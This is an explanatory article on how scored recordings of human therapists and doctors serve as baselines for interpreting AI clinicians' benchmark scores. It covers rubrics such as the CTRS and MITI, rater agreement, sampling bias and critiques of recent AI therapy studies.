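# Recorded real-world consultations as a baseline for scoring AI clinicians

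## Why a benchmark needs a human reference

An AI clinician is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that conducts some or all of a consultation with a patient. Researchers test these systems by scoring their consultations against a list of things a good clinician does. Some researchers also score recordings or written records of human clinicians' consultations with real patients, and interpret the AI's score by comparing it with this baseline. Much of this work comes from psychotherapy, where therapists have long recorded sessions so that supervisors can rate them.

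*MyMentorLLM* (Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella, July 2026) had language models play trainee therapists in simulated sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment that works on a patient's thoughts and habits. One model averaged 48 out of 66 on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which supervisors use to rate CBT sessions. You can't tell from that score alone whether the model did well. In an earlier study, 1,264 recorded sessions by 413 community clinicians averaged 31, and by convention a competent session scores at least 40. The model's average is above both, but the comparison is loose because a language model marked its sessions, while the clinicians' scores come from the earlier study.

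### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In a well-known benchmark of school mathematics, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is a set of word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the answer key. A consultation has no such key, because two good doctors will talk to the same patient in different words.

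Designers therefore use a rubric, which is a list of items with rules for scoring each one. The CTRS has eleven items, such as setting an agenda and assigning homework, each scored from 0 to 6. *MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) scores medical conversations on 105 items from 1 to 4. *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark drawn from consultations at a Chinese internet hospital, has a separate rubric for every case and includes items that deduct points for unsafe or unsupported statements.

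Trained human raters are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use an AI judge, a language model that reads the transcript and scores it against the rubric. Fajardo and colleagues first have the judge write a discussion of the conversation, as a panel of experts with differing views might hold it. A model then uses that discussion to score each rubric item.

A test consultation also needs a patient. Medical schools have for decades hired actors, whom they call standardized patients, to portray the same case to one student after another. The term simulated patient covers both these actors and language models that play a patient from a written profile. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) used language models in *TherapyGym* because, they argue, tests on real patients at scale would raise problems of consent and risk, and would expose people repeatedly to poor therapists. Simulations are also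 quick to repeat. Fajardo and colleagues ran 7,097 conversations between nine models and 366 simulated patients. They used language models as the doctor, the patient and the judge, which they list as a limitation, and no human clinician took the test.

### Baseline, gold standard, pass mark and ceiling

An AI's score can be compared with four different things, which discussions of medical AI often confuse. An invented case shows how they differ. An AI clinician talks with a 60-year-old woman who has had headaches for two weeks, and advises painkillers and rest. A judge gives the consultation 30 points out of 50.

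| Reference | What it is | In the invented case | How the AI's result reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | What clinicians did or scored | Recorded headache consultations average 24 | Better than usual practice |
| Gold standard | What is correct | A scan next day shows bleeding around the brain | Wrong |
| Pass mark | What is acceptable | A panel of doctors has set 35 | Fail |
| Ceiling | The most the test allows | 50 | 60% of the maximum |

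All four readings are true. A company could advertise the baseline comparison and a regulator could refuse approval because of the pass mark, without either misreporting anything.

A gold standard is a reference that people take to be correct, so any departure from it counts as an error. Simulated patients come with one because their designers wrote the illness into the profile. Real consultations often lack one because the record gives the doctor's conclusion, which may be wrong. A human baseline is therefore not a gold standard by default. Zhou and colleagues drafted each rubric from the treating physician's actual reply, then had physicians revise it, removing or changing items that fitted only that reply. This is a sensible precaution, but a rubric that starts from the doctor's own words may still favour the doctor a little.

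Medical education has a literature on how to choose pass marks, known as standard setting. A definition quoted in *Standard setting* calls it "the process of deciding what is good enough". A pass mark can be relative, so that passing depends on how the other candidates did, or absolute, so that it does not. In the Angoff method, the best-known absolute one, a panel of judges estimates the probability that a barely competent candidate would get each item right, and the estimates add up to the pass mark. In borderline regression, examiners give every candidate a checklist score and an overall verdict, and the pass mark is the checklist score that corresponds to a verdict of "borderline". *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* describes this method as more defensible than a flat 50%, which is arbitrary. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice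 Examinations in Medical Education* notes that no gold standard exists for the cutoff, which varies with the method and the panel. The same paper warns that relative marks can promote incompetent candidates. This warning applies to AI clinicians because using the human average as the pass mark sets a relative standard, which is easier to meet if the clinicians in the comparison group are weak.

A benchmark's ceiling can mean the top of its scale or the best score anyone can achieve, and the two differ. On 200 of Zhou and colleagues' cases, replies that physicians had written during routine work scored 50.33%. Replies from physicians with ample time and free access to reference materials scored 60.07%, still far below the formal maximum of 100%. The best model scored 50.66%, about level with the routine replies and about ten points below the others. Zhou and colleagues therefore call the routine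 replies an "operational baseline" and say that they do not mark the limit of what physicians can do.

### What real sessions add

A rubric score is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. In *MEDPI*, the strongest model, GPT-5, scored between 60% and 70% in core areas such as medical competence and patient safety, and Fajardo and colleagues concluded that this falls well below what safe deployment would require. They may be right, but they don't say what score would be enough, and because no clinician took the test, a reader cannot know whether a good family doctor would have scored 65% or 95%. Their scale adds to the doubt because they treat an item score of 3 out of 4 as competent, and that score converts to 67%, about what GPT-5 scored.

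A benchmark score also depends on who does the marking. Huang and colleagues had three AI judges score the same 30 conversations from 0 to 1, using the same rubric and instructions. The average score was 0.19 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.31 from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.44 from o3-mini. Zhou and colleagues had a panel of physicians and three AI judges mark the same 200 replies from one model. The physicians' average was 59%, and the AI judges' averages ranged from 49% to 53%. When one judge marks both human and AI sessions, its leniency affects both scores, so the difference between them is easier to trust than either score alone, provided the judge is equally lenient with both kinds of session.

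Human scores also show how far a model is from the human average. The scores of the 1,264 therapy sessions had a standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, of 11 points, so the model that scored 48 was about one and a half standard deviations above the human mean. If the human scores follow a bell curve, roughly one session in sixteen would do as well, which is more useful to know than "73%".

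Real sessions also expose rubric items that hardly any clinician meets. Huang and colleagues ran their AI judge over 133 counselling sessions conducted by human clinicians. Even the 110 sessions that the providers of the recordings had labelled high quality averaged 0.16 out of 1 for setting an agenda and 0.14 for assigning homework. A designer who saw only that a model scored 0.2 on homework would report a serious weakness, but the human average of 0.14 is a reason to question what the item measures. The counsellors may have been neglecting something useful. However, agendas and homework are typical of CBT, and a counsellor who works in another way has no reason to use them, so the rubric may not suit the sessions.

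*MentalHospital* (2026), which tests psychiatric interviewing with simulated patients, had a similar result. Its eight human experts averaged 4.25 for professional interviewing but only 1.22 for expressed empathy, while the best models reached 2.16 for empathy. The experts' low score could mean that experienced psychiatrists lack warmth, or that the item rewards spoken sympathy they consider unnecessary.

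Some rating scales allow for justified omissions. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) uses one for therapy with people who have serious mental illness. Supervisors can mark an element of treatment as "appropriately omitted", and the researchers count that as no error, just as if the therapist had included it properly. Many rubrics for AI have no such option, so a model that mechanically does everything on the list will outscore a therapist who left something out for a good reason.

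A third use of the recordings is to check the AI judge, whose scores for a model are worth little if it cannot separate good human sessions from bad ones. The 133 sessions included 23 that the providers had labelled low quality, and Huang and colleagues did not show the judge any of the labels. It gave the high-quality group an average of 0.41 and the low-quality group 0.13. If one session is picked at random from each group, the judge ranks the better one higher about 93% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge can sort sessions, but weaker evidence that its absolute scores are accurate. The high-quality group's average of 0.41 equals about 27 points on the full 66-point scale, far below the conventional mark of 40. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* tests AI scoring more closely, using 1,800 supervisor ratings (60 items for each of 30 full-length sessions) to compare an AI judge with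 supervisors item by item.

Comparing a model with both good and poor human sessions gives a better idea of its quality than comparing it with a single human average. *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (2024) compared models with high-quality and low-quality counselling sessions between people. The models scored above the low-quality sessions and below the high-quality ones on the feelings that simulated clients reported afterwards.

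Finally, recorded practice shows what care patients would get without the AI, which matters most when deciding whether to deploy it. The hospital behind *MedRealMM* handled more than 490,000 consultations a day in 2024. It limits the length of each message and expects doctors to answer within about 20 seconds. Even under that pressure, the doctors' replies scored higher than those of all 19 models on the full set of 5,620 cases. Two of the models met more of the desirable criteria than the doctors did, but the doctors incurred fewer penalties for unsafe or unsupported statements. This comparison is useful to a patient choosing between that service and one of those models, but less useful to a patient with no clinician at all. Rizzi and colleagues cite a median of 1.3 mental health specialists per 10,000 people worldwide, and for many people the alternative to an AI therapist is a waiting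 list or nothing.

### How researchers make the comparison

Many benchmarks have no human reference. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 32.4% compared the models with a human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks that test models on images and found a human baseline in 49, only one of which stated a time limit for the people who took the test. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) checked 115 human baselines against a list of good practices and found shortcomings in how researchers build and report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological risks, asks evaluators to describe the people in their baseline or, if they have no baseline, to explain why and offer another point of reference.

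*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) gives the usual advice, which is to test people on the same tasks as the AI under the same conditions, and recommends a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A clinical benchmark needs clinicians instead, and recordings of real sessions don't match the AI's conditions, because the recorded therapist met a real patient, perhaps for the eighth time, while the AI met a simulated one for the first time. Researchers handle this problem in several ways. The most direct is to score human recordings and AI sessions on the same scale and compare the results. In replay, researchers give the model the patient's recorded words up to some point and score its next response. Others count how often the AI's diagnosis or plan matches the treating clinician's for the same patient. Clinicians can also take the same test as the AI, as in *Towards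 Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), where ten American primary care physicians held video consultations with trained patient actors and a panel of 20 physicians rated the recordings. Some researchers follow real patients after treatment and measure whether those who used the AI got better.

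## How recorded sessions become a baseline

Rizzi and colleagues compared their models with 1,264 therapy sessions that Goldberg, Baldwin and colleagues originally used in *The Structure of Competence* (2020) to find out which items of the CTRS rise and fall together. Turning sessions like these into a baseline involves choosing whom to record, getting consent, transcribing, picking a rubric, training raters, scoring, and summarising the scores. Each step can raise or lower the human average before any AI is involved.

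### Who gets recorded

The 413 clinicians worked at 26 agencies in the Beck Community Initiative, a programme in which the University of Pennsylvania teaches CBT to staff of a large public mental health system. They attended workshops and then six months of weekly group consultation. They submitted recordings of their sessions from before the workshops, after them, three months into the consultation period, at its end, and two years later. Goldberg and colleagues used sessions from all these points because their statistical method works best when scores vary widely.

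That choice suits their question but makes the average hard to use as a picture of ordinary practice. The 294 sessions from before training averaged 19.88 out of 66, and the 280 from the six-month follow-up averaged 38.80. The overall average of 31 depends on how many sessions came from each stage, so a different mix could have put it anywhere from about 20 to about 39, even if the clinicians had done exactly the same work. Rizzi and colleagues acknowledge that the data describe trainees, not experts.

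Someone also has to choose which of a clinician's sessions to score. In *Internet-Based Cognitive Therapy for Social Anxiety Disorder in Hong Kong*, each therapist picked one session for the lead researcher to rate, excluding the first and last. Most people would pick a session that went well, so scores gathered this way probably reflect a therapist's better work. The trial in *Mental healthcare in paediatric epilepsy clinics* avoided this problem because an independent member of the trials unit drew 251 sessions at random from the 2,269 available. Goldberg and colleagues don't describe how their clinicians picked the recordings they sent in. If the clinicians favoured good ones, the published scores overstate their usual standard.

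Patients can also refuse to be recorded. Roth, Myles-Hooton and Branson (2019), in *Judging clinical competence using structured observation tools*, studied recordings that trainee therapists in England had submitted for assessment. Every client had given written consent and, when agreeing to be recorded for training, was told that researchers might also use the recordings. People who decline are missing from the collection, and they may well be the more ashamed or mistrustful patients, whose sessions are harder to run. Raters using the CTRS form are asked to allow for how difficult the patient seems, but they can only do that for patients they hear. Simulated patients never refuse, so an AI's test cases aren't selected in this way.

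Clinicians may also behave differently because they know someone will listen, which is called the Hawthorne effect. Goldberg and colleagues raise it as a possible influence on their own data, but they had no unrecorded sessions to compare with, so the size of the effect is unknown. *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications* reports that clinicians in this programme also had to score at least 40 on a recorded session by the end of training to count as successfully trained. That gave them a reason to set a careful agenda and assign homework in that session, even if they did not usually do so. The baseline would then be too high as a measure of everyday care. Routinely recording all sessions and drawing a sample afterwards should reduce the problem, because clinicians could not prepare for one session in particular.

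### From sound to text

The raters in the Beck programme listened to audio, but AI judges usually read transcripts, which leave out much of what those raters heard. The Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021) reserves the top score for understanding for therapists who convey it through "appropriate verbal and non-verbal responses", and gives a sympathetic tone of voice as the example. A transcript doesn't show whether a therapist said "mm, that sounds hard" gently or inattentively.

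A transcript records everything a text chatbot did but omits whatever a human therapist conveyed by voice or face. Transcripts of speech also preserve false starts and interruptions, which can make a competent therapist look muddled and show a judge which sessions had human therapists. Removing names and places to protect patients can make the therapist seem vaguer than they were. The CTRS form allows raters to work from video, audio, a transcript or live observation, but scores from these four sources may not be interchangeable.

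### What the CTRS measures

Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck wrote the scale in 1980. For each item, the form describes performance at scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, and raters use the odd numbers for anything in between. On the guided discovery item, a therapist who lectures or cross-examines the patient gets 0, one who relies too heavily on persuasion gets 2, and one who mostly helps the patient see new perspectives by weighing evidence and alternatives gets 4.

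The table lists all eleven items. The third column gives the average for the human sessions in Goldberg and colleagues' sample. The last column comes from Huang and colleagues, who had two licensed CBT practitioners independently score some of the same dialogues. It shows the practitioners' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

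| Item | What earns a high score | Human average (0–6) | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Agreeing on specific problems for the session and keeping to them | 2.53 | 0.46 |
| Feedback | Checking that the patient follows and asking for reactions | 2.39 | 0.66 |
| Understanding | Grasping what the patient says and implies, and showing it | 3.24 | 0.44 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | Warmth, genuineness, confidence, professionalism | 3.96 | 0.37 |
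| Collaboration | Working with the patient as a team | 3.27 | 0.57 |
| Pacing | Using the time well and tactfully limiting digressions | 2.92 | 0.72 |
| Guided discovery | Helping patients reach their own conclusions | 2.73 | 0.23 |
| Key cognitions or behaviours | Focusing on the thoughts and actions behind the problem | 2.84 | 0.41 |
| Strategy for change | A coherent, promising plan that uses CBT methods | 2.69 | 0.55 |
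| CBT technique | Applying those methods skilfully | 2.33 | 0.35 |
| Homework | Reviewing last week's task and setting a tailored new one | 2.14 | 0.70 |

The practitioners agreed well on homework and feedback, which a rater can point to in the text. They agreed poorly on guided discovery, where the rater must judge whether a question opened up the patient's thinking or steered it. Agreement on agenda was only 0.46, even though it seems easy to spot. These figures are rough because they come from AI therapists talking to simulated patients for ten turns, and both practitioners scored only about 23 of the 116 dialogues. Huang and colleagues dropped guided discovery and CBT technique from the score they used to train their model because agreement was so low. If a benchmark reports that a model beat humans on guided discovery, the result depends on a skill that two specialists can hardly score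 alike.

Goldberg and colleagues found that within a clinician's sessions the items form three groups. In their sample, the three relationship items (understanding, interpersonal effectiveness and collaboration) averaged about 3.5, the four items on CBT methods averaged 2.6, and the four on session structure (agenda, feedback, pacing and homework) averaged 2.5. An AI could match the human total while being much warmer and much less organised, so it is worth reporting the three subscores as well as the total. The grouping may not hold for every kind of patient. Affrunti and Creed (2019) found in *The Factor Structure of the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* that the items cluster differently in sessions with adults and with children.

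The scale is also biased towards the therapy of its time. Goldberg and colleagues note that it emphasises cognitive techniques and that the word "exposure" never appears in its manual. Exposure, in which patients gradually face what they fear, is central to modern treatment of anxiety. A therapist who spends a session on exposure, such as helping a patient touch a doorknob they fear, may therefore score poorly however skilled they are.

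### What the MITI measures

The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) is for motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor tries to draw out the patient's own reasons for changing, such as drinking less, and avoids arguing for change. In the fourth version, coders listen to a segment of about 20 minutes and give four overall ratings from 1 to 5. Two ratings cover technique, meaning how well the counsellor encourages talk in favour of change and avoids encouraging talk against it. The other two cover partnership and empathy. Coders also count specific things the counsellor does, such as asking a question, persuading, confronting, affirming, or offering a reflection, which is a statement that gives back what the patient said.

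Coders calculate ratios from the counts. Suppose a counsellor asks 10 questions and makes 15 reflections, 6 of which are "complex", meaning that they add something to the patient's words. The ratio of reflections to questions is 1.5, and 40% of the reflections are complex. The MITI manual sets the thresholds for fair practice at a ratio of 1 and 40% complex reflections, and for good practice at a ratio of 2 and 50%, so this counsellor meets both thresholds for fair practice but neither for good practice. The thresholds rest on expert opinion, so the MITI needs human reference data as much as the CTRS does.

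The choice between the two scales can determine which clinician scores higher. A motivational interviewer loses points on the CTRS for leaving out agendas and homework, and a CBT therapist who asks many questions during guided discovery would have a low ratio of reflections to questions on the MITI.

### Training raters and checking that they agree

The most serious problem Young and Beck saw in raters was the halo effect, in which a rater who thinks the therapist is good rates every item high. They suggest writing down good and bad observations while listening, instead of forming one overall impression. Goldberg and colleagues found that scores on the eleven items were very consistent with one another (0.94 out of a maximum of 1). Skill at therapy may really be that general, or the halo effect may have influenced the raters somewhat, and the consistency score alone isn't enough to determine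 which.

In training, each of the programme's 31 doctoral-level expert raters had to score five recordings in a row within one point of the reference score on every item, and agree with the reference on whether the total reached 40. They then met regularly to score the same recording separately and discuss the differences. But only one person rated each of the 1,264 sessions, so Goldberg and colleagues could not calculate agreement between raters for their own sample.

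Researchers usually express agreement on the total score as an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between sessions rather than from the raters. Published figures for the CTRS and its variants differ widely. Vallis, Shaw and Dobson reported 0.59 in 1986. Goldberg and colleagues cite 0.84 for the larger set of ratings from which they drew theirs. *Relationships between clinician-level attributes* gives 0.61 for the same programme, based on 15 sessions that all its training consultants rated, though for 93% of those sessions the consultants agreed on whether the score reached 40. Kühne, Meister and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable Are Therapeutic Competence Ratings?*, pooled 20 studies of several scales and got 0.82, with large differences between studies.

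Roth and colleagues found much less agreement. Six experienced CBT tutors, who had all trained on a revised version of the scale and met every year to align their scoring, independently rated the same 25 recordings. Their agreement was 0.42, or 0.52 without the one tutor who kept disagreeing with the rest. The tutors had to explain their scores, which showed where they disagreed. When a therapist used a skill well at one point and badly at another, some tutors averaged the two and others scored the best or worst moment. When a therapist set up a technique properly but used it on a side issue, some gave a low score for the choice of issue and others gave a high score for the execution.

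Another study that Roth and colleagues describe offers a likely explanation for the gap between 0.42 and 0.82. Two raters from the research team agreed at 0.94, but adding an outside expert lowered the figure to 0.47. People who score together come to share a standard, which may differ from another group's. High agreement within the Beck programme therefore indicates that its raters were consistent with each other, but a second group of experts might still have put the human average five points higher or lower. An AI judge wasn't part of the programme's meetings, so comparing its scores with the raters' is like adding the outside expert.

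Averaging scores from more raters increases reliability. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Starting from Roth and colleagues' 0.42, two raters would reach 0.59 and six would reach 0.81. Some studies in Kühne and colleagues' review report the reliability of two raters' average, so their figures are higher than a single rater's would be.

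Each session in the Goldberg sample had only one rater, so its score contains considerable error. The usual estimate of that error is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of (1 − reliability). With a standard deviation of 11.1, the error is 4.4 points if the reliability is 0.84 and 6.9 points if it is 0.61. A session that scored 36 could easily deserve 40. These errors largely cancel out in the average of 1,264 sessions, but they make the human scores vary more than the actual quality of the sessions.

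### Placing a score in the distribution

Once raters have scored the sessions, the designer has a reference distribution, the full spread of human scores. The designer can place an AI's score in it by its distance from the human average in standard deviations, or by its percentile, the share of human sessions that scored lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, the distance gives the percentile. Suppose an AI therapist scores 45:

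| Human comparison group | Average | Standard deviation | Distance of 45 above the average | Approximate percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,264 sessions | 31.04 | 11.10 | 1.3 standard deviations | 90th |
| Before training (294) | 19.88 | 6.98 | 3.6 standard deviations | Above the 99th |
| Six-month follow-up (280) | 38.80 | 8.88 | 0.7 standard deviations | 76th |

The same AI scores far above clinicians who haven't yet studied CBT, but is only good compared with those who have. A headline that gives the 90th percentile without naming the comparison group would be accurate but hard to interpret.

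The bell curve is an approximation, and it is least reliable for the whole sample, which mixes beginners with trained clinicians. Counting the sessions that scored below 45 would be more accurate, but that requires the individual scores. Rizzi and colleagues had access only to published summaries, so they used those to reconstruct the distribution of scores for each item.

The clinicians also contributed about three sessions each, and sessions by the same clinician tend to resemble each other, so a second session adds less information than one by someone new. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of sessions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per clinician and ρ (rho) is the correlation between sessions by the same clinician. With m at 3.06, a ρ of 0.5 would give a divisor of 1 + 2.06 × 0.5 = 2.03, and the 1,264 sessions would provide about as much information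 as 620 independent ones.

Goldberg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between sessions by the same clinician, which lowers the divisor to 1.25 and makes the sample worth about 1,010 independent sessions. That correlation is probably too low for clinicians at any one stage, because the sample includes many people's sessions from both before and after training, so their improvement counts as variation within the clinician. Clustering still has little effect on the precision of the average. The 95% margin of error is about 0.7 points with a correlation of 0.12 and 0.9 points with 0.5, while the averages before and after training are 19 points apart. However, the averages are precise only for the mix of clinicians and sessions the researchers collected.

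The low correlation means that most of the variation lies between sessions by the same person, and Goldberg and colleagues suggest that competence may be a property of sessions more than of therapists. If 12% of the variance lies between clinicians, their long-run averages have a standard deviation of only about 3.8 points, compared with 11.1 for single sessions. An AI that averages 45 over hundreds of sessions is therefore 1.3 standard deviations above the typical human session but more than 3.5 above the typical clinician. Comparing the AI with sessions helps answer how often a patient would have a better hour with a human, while comparing it with clinicians helps answer where it would rank among the staff.

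### Sessions from public video sites

Goldberg and colleagues published scores, but recordings of patients in treatment can't simply be posted online for other researchers to score again. Designers who want to run their own judge over human sessions therefore often use transcripts of public videos. Three collections are commonly used. HOPE contains 212 counselling sessions from YouTube, with about 12,900 utterances. AnnoMI, which has 133 sessions, and the High-Low Quality Counseling set both draw on YouTube and Vimeo, and label each session as high or low quality according to the principles of motivational interviewing.

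These collections leave out most of what happens in a clinic. People usually post therapy sessions online to teach something, and few patients in real distress would agree to it. AnnoMI's compilers describe its transcripts as demonstrations of good and bad motivational interviewing. In the bad demonstrations, the counsellor deliberately lectures and interrupts, which makes the sessions easy to recognise. The clear gap that Huang and colleagues' judge found between high-quality and low-quality sessions in AnnoMI is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because mediocre sessions by well-meaning clinicians are harder to sort. The labels also have only two levels, so they don't show where an average clinician would fall.

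Rizzi and colleagues point out that HOPE also pools different kinds of counselling and doesn't separate patients by disorder. They used it only for a rough comparison of the emotions that therapists and patients express. Researchers remove further sessions to suit their experiments. *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* excluded return visits without enough background and sessions with only a few turns, which left 213 high-quality and 87 low-quality sessions. This makes sense for building simulated clients, but much of real therapy consists of return visits.

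Academic publishers also sell collections of therapy transcripts to university libraries for teaching and research. These can include long courses of treatment with real patients, which public videos rarely do. They generally leave out the audio and any sessions the editors didn't select, and licences can restrict what researchers enter into a commercial model.

Public videos are useful for checking that a judge can tell very good counselling from very bad. A sample like Goldberg and colleagues' gives a much better estimate of what patients usually get, even though its clinicians were at different stages of training, because they were seeing their own clients and trained experts scored the full range of their work.

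### What to report about a baseline

Wei and colleagues drew on measurement theory and AI evaluation research to make a checklist, which they applied to 115 human baselines. They object that people often call models "super-human" based on comparisons run and documented too loosely to measure the difference between models and people. *HumanVQA* shows the documentation problem in its audit of image benchmarks. Of the 49 benchmarks with a human baseline, 47 reported its score, but only one reported the screen resolution.

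The reporting criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* work just as well for therapy. Evaluators should state the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. They should describe the test conditions, including the resources people could use, and report any differences between the human test and the AI's. If the figure summarising human performance is neither an average nor the same measure used for the model, they should briefly justify the choice.

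The Goldberg sample does well on the first group of criteria. The paper gives the number of clinicians, sessions and raters, describes the training programme that supplied them, and publishes the average, standard deviation and range for every item. The sample is weaker on conditions. The programme collected no information about the clients, so a reader can't tell how ill they were, what they were being treated for or whether they got better. Clients also had no identifying codes, and some appear more than once, so nobody can separate the effect of a difficult client from that of a difficult session.

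Goldberg and colleagues' study did not include AI, so researchers who reuse its data have to report how the human and AI tests differed. In Rizzi and colleagues' case, the two tests differed in many ways. The clinicians spoke with real clients of a public service, at various stages of treatment, and experts scored the audio. The models held first interviews of exactly 31 turns with three simulated patients, in Italian, and a language model scored the transcripts. In six of the seven set-ups, the model that scored the transcripts had also played both the therapist and the patient.

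## AI and human sessions scored on the same scale

The simplest use of a human baseline is to score an AI's sessions on the same scale as the human ones and compare the averages. Some researchers compare models with ordinary clinicians, and others with sessions already labelled good or bad. The models often match or beat the humans. But the same raters have seldom scored both the AI and human sessions, so any gap between the averages may come from differences in scoring.

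### Models against community clinicians

Rizzi and colleagues built MyMentorLLM to give trainee therapists practice, not to rank AI therapists. Language models play three roles in each of its 2,100 sessions. A simulated patient, based on a published case of depression, generalised anxiety or borderline personality disorder, talks to a simulated trainee. A simulated supervisor then reads the transcript, scores it on the CTRS and gives the trainee feedback. The trainee makes a diagnosis before the feedback, can change it afterwards, and finally picks the five most important symptoms from a list of 35. Rizzi and colleagues tested seven set-ups, each pairing a model with text, synthesised speech or native speech, and ran each one 100 times with each patient.

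The averages of the seven set-ups ranged from 29.97 to 55.99. The highest average was (55.99 − 31.04) / 11.10, or about 2.2 standard deviations, above the average of the Goldberg sample. If the human scores follow a bell curve, an average session with this AI trainee scores higher than almost 99% of the clinicians' sessions. Its average is also 1.9 standard deviations above that of the 280 sessions recorded six months into the clinicians' training.

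The results on symptoms make this hard to believe. The table shows four of the set-ups.

| Set-up | Average CTRS total | Distance from the human average | Accuracy in naming symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B, text | 55.99 | 2.2 standard deviations above | 19–26% |
| Gemma-4-12B, text | 50.66 | 1.8 above | 86–87% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, text | 41.15 | 0.9 above | 95.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, native speech | 29.97 | 0.1 below | 86–87% |

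Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest model in the study, earned the highest marks for therapy but did little better than guessing at identifying what was wrong with the patient. Among the three text set-ups in the table, models that were better at naming symptoms had lower CTRS scores. Some of Gemma-4-E2B's poor result may be due to the scoring rule, which gave a session zero if the trainee did not name exactly five symptoms. Even so, a therapist who understood patients better than 99% of clinicians should be better at identifying their symptoms.

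The marking is the most likely cause. Gemma-4-E2B marked itself, as the models did in every set-up except the native speech one, and gave itself an average of 6.00 out of 6 for understanding across 300 text sessions. Its feedback was also poor. When Gemma-4-E2B started with the right diagnosis, it dropped that diagnosis after the supervisor's comments in 12% to 16% of sessions, and its overall accuracy fell. The larger models almost never dropped a correct diagnosis.

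A second difficulty is that Rizzi and colleagues told the trainee to perform each CTRS item at the median human score in the Goldberg sample. The median for agenda was 2, so the instructions described an agenda that was vague or incomplete. A model that followed its instructions perfectly and was scored by an accurate judge would therefore total close to the human average. If a model totals 56, it failed to play a mediocre therapist, or the judge was lenient, or both. On agenda, the six set-ups that scored higher than the humans overall got between 3.6 and 4.3, although their instructions described a 2.

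This also affects how to read the one set-up that matched the humans. Rizzi and colleagues present its score of 29.97 as evidence that native speech reproduces human competence. But the model playing the trainee had instructions to perform at about that level, so following them would produce this score, and the result doesn't show how well the model could perform if instructed to do its best.

It also does not show that speech caused the difference. The native speech set-up used a different family of models from the others, and it was the only one with a separate judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, because the speech model could not produce scores in the required format. A stricter judge alone could explain the lower score. The two Gemma models ran in both text and synthesised speech and scored only 2.5 and 3.3 points lower in speech, while native speech scored 11 points below the next lowest set-up.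 The judge also read a transcript in every case, so a hesitation or a change of tone could affect the score only if it changed the words. Rizzi and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of speech from the effects of the model and the supervisor.

The full set of sessions is public, so another group could settle much of this inexpensively by having a single strong judge mark all 2,100 transcripts. If Gemma-4-E2B dropped to the bottom of the ranking and the native speech sessions rose, the problem would lie in the original marking. It would be even better to have human supervisors score as few as 50 of the transcripts without knowing which model produced them.

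### One chatbot score, two human averages

In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Arthur Bran Herbener of Aarhus University and colleagues gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate psychological distress one session of CBT with a chatbot. Dolan (2026) describes the set-up in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*. The participants were university students with problems such as presentation anxiety or perfectionism, and the researchers excluded anyone with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder. Each session lasted 30 minutes and contained 49 messages on average. A second model tracked the time and the conversation, and prompted the chatbot to move from building rapport to working on the problem and then to closing. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the CTRS.

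The chatbot reached the conventional mark of 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions (46%). For comparison, Herbener and colleagues pooled 18 earlier studies in which raters had scored human therapists on the same scale. The therapists averaged 40.3, and the chatbot averaged 38.1 after adjustment.

Whether 38.1 is a good score depends on which humans supply the comparison:

| Human reference | Human average | Chatbot's 38.1 compared with it |
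|---|---|---|
| Goldberg sample, before CBT training | 19.88 | 18.2 points above |
| Goldberg sample, all sessions | 31.04 | 7.1 points above |
| Goldberg sample, six-month follow-up | 38.80 | 0.7 points below |
| Pooled studies in Herbener and colleagues | 40.3 | 2.2 points below |

From the same scores, a company could report that its chatbot outperformed about 74% of community clinicians' sessions, and a critic could report that it fell short of the average human therapist and the pass mark. The pooled therapists averaged nine points higher than the community clinicians, more than four times the gap between the pooled therapists and the chatbot. The pooled therapists were probably more experienced or better selected, since researchers tend to score sessions in trials and training programmes, where they have a reason to want good CBT.

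The pooled average also hides large differences between studies. Across all 17 studies, the chatbot scored 0.30 standard deviations below the therapists. In the six studies with the best methods the difference was 0.08, too small to distinguish from chance, and in five studies of medium quality the chatbot scored 0.52 above the therapists. If these groups don't overlap, six studies remain, presumably those with the weakest methods. Therapists in those six must have scored far above the chatbot to pull the overall result below zero, by more than a full standard deviation if every study counts equally. Weak methods may inflate therapists' scores, for instance when therapists choose which session to submit or when the raters know them. If so, the six best studies give the fairer reference, and the chatbot was about level with their therapists.

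The claim that the scores were about level also needs qualification. The raters knew that they were scoring a chatbot, which could have raised or lowered their scores. They scored text using a scale meant for recordings. They may also have understood the scale differently from the raters in the earlier studies, as Herbener suggested to Dolan. The students had milder problems than most patients, and a single session doesn't include reviewing last week's homework or planning a course of treatment.

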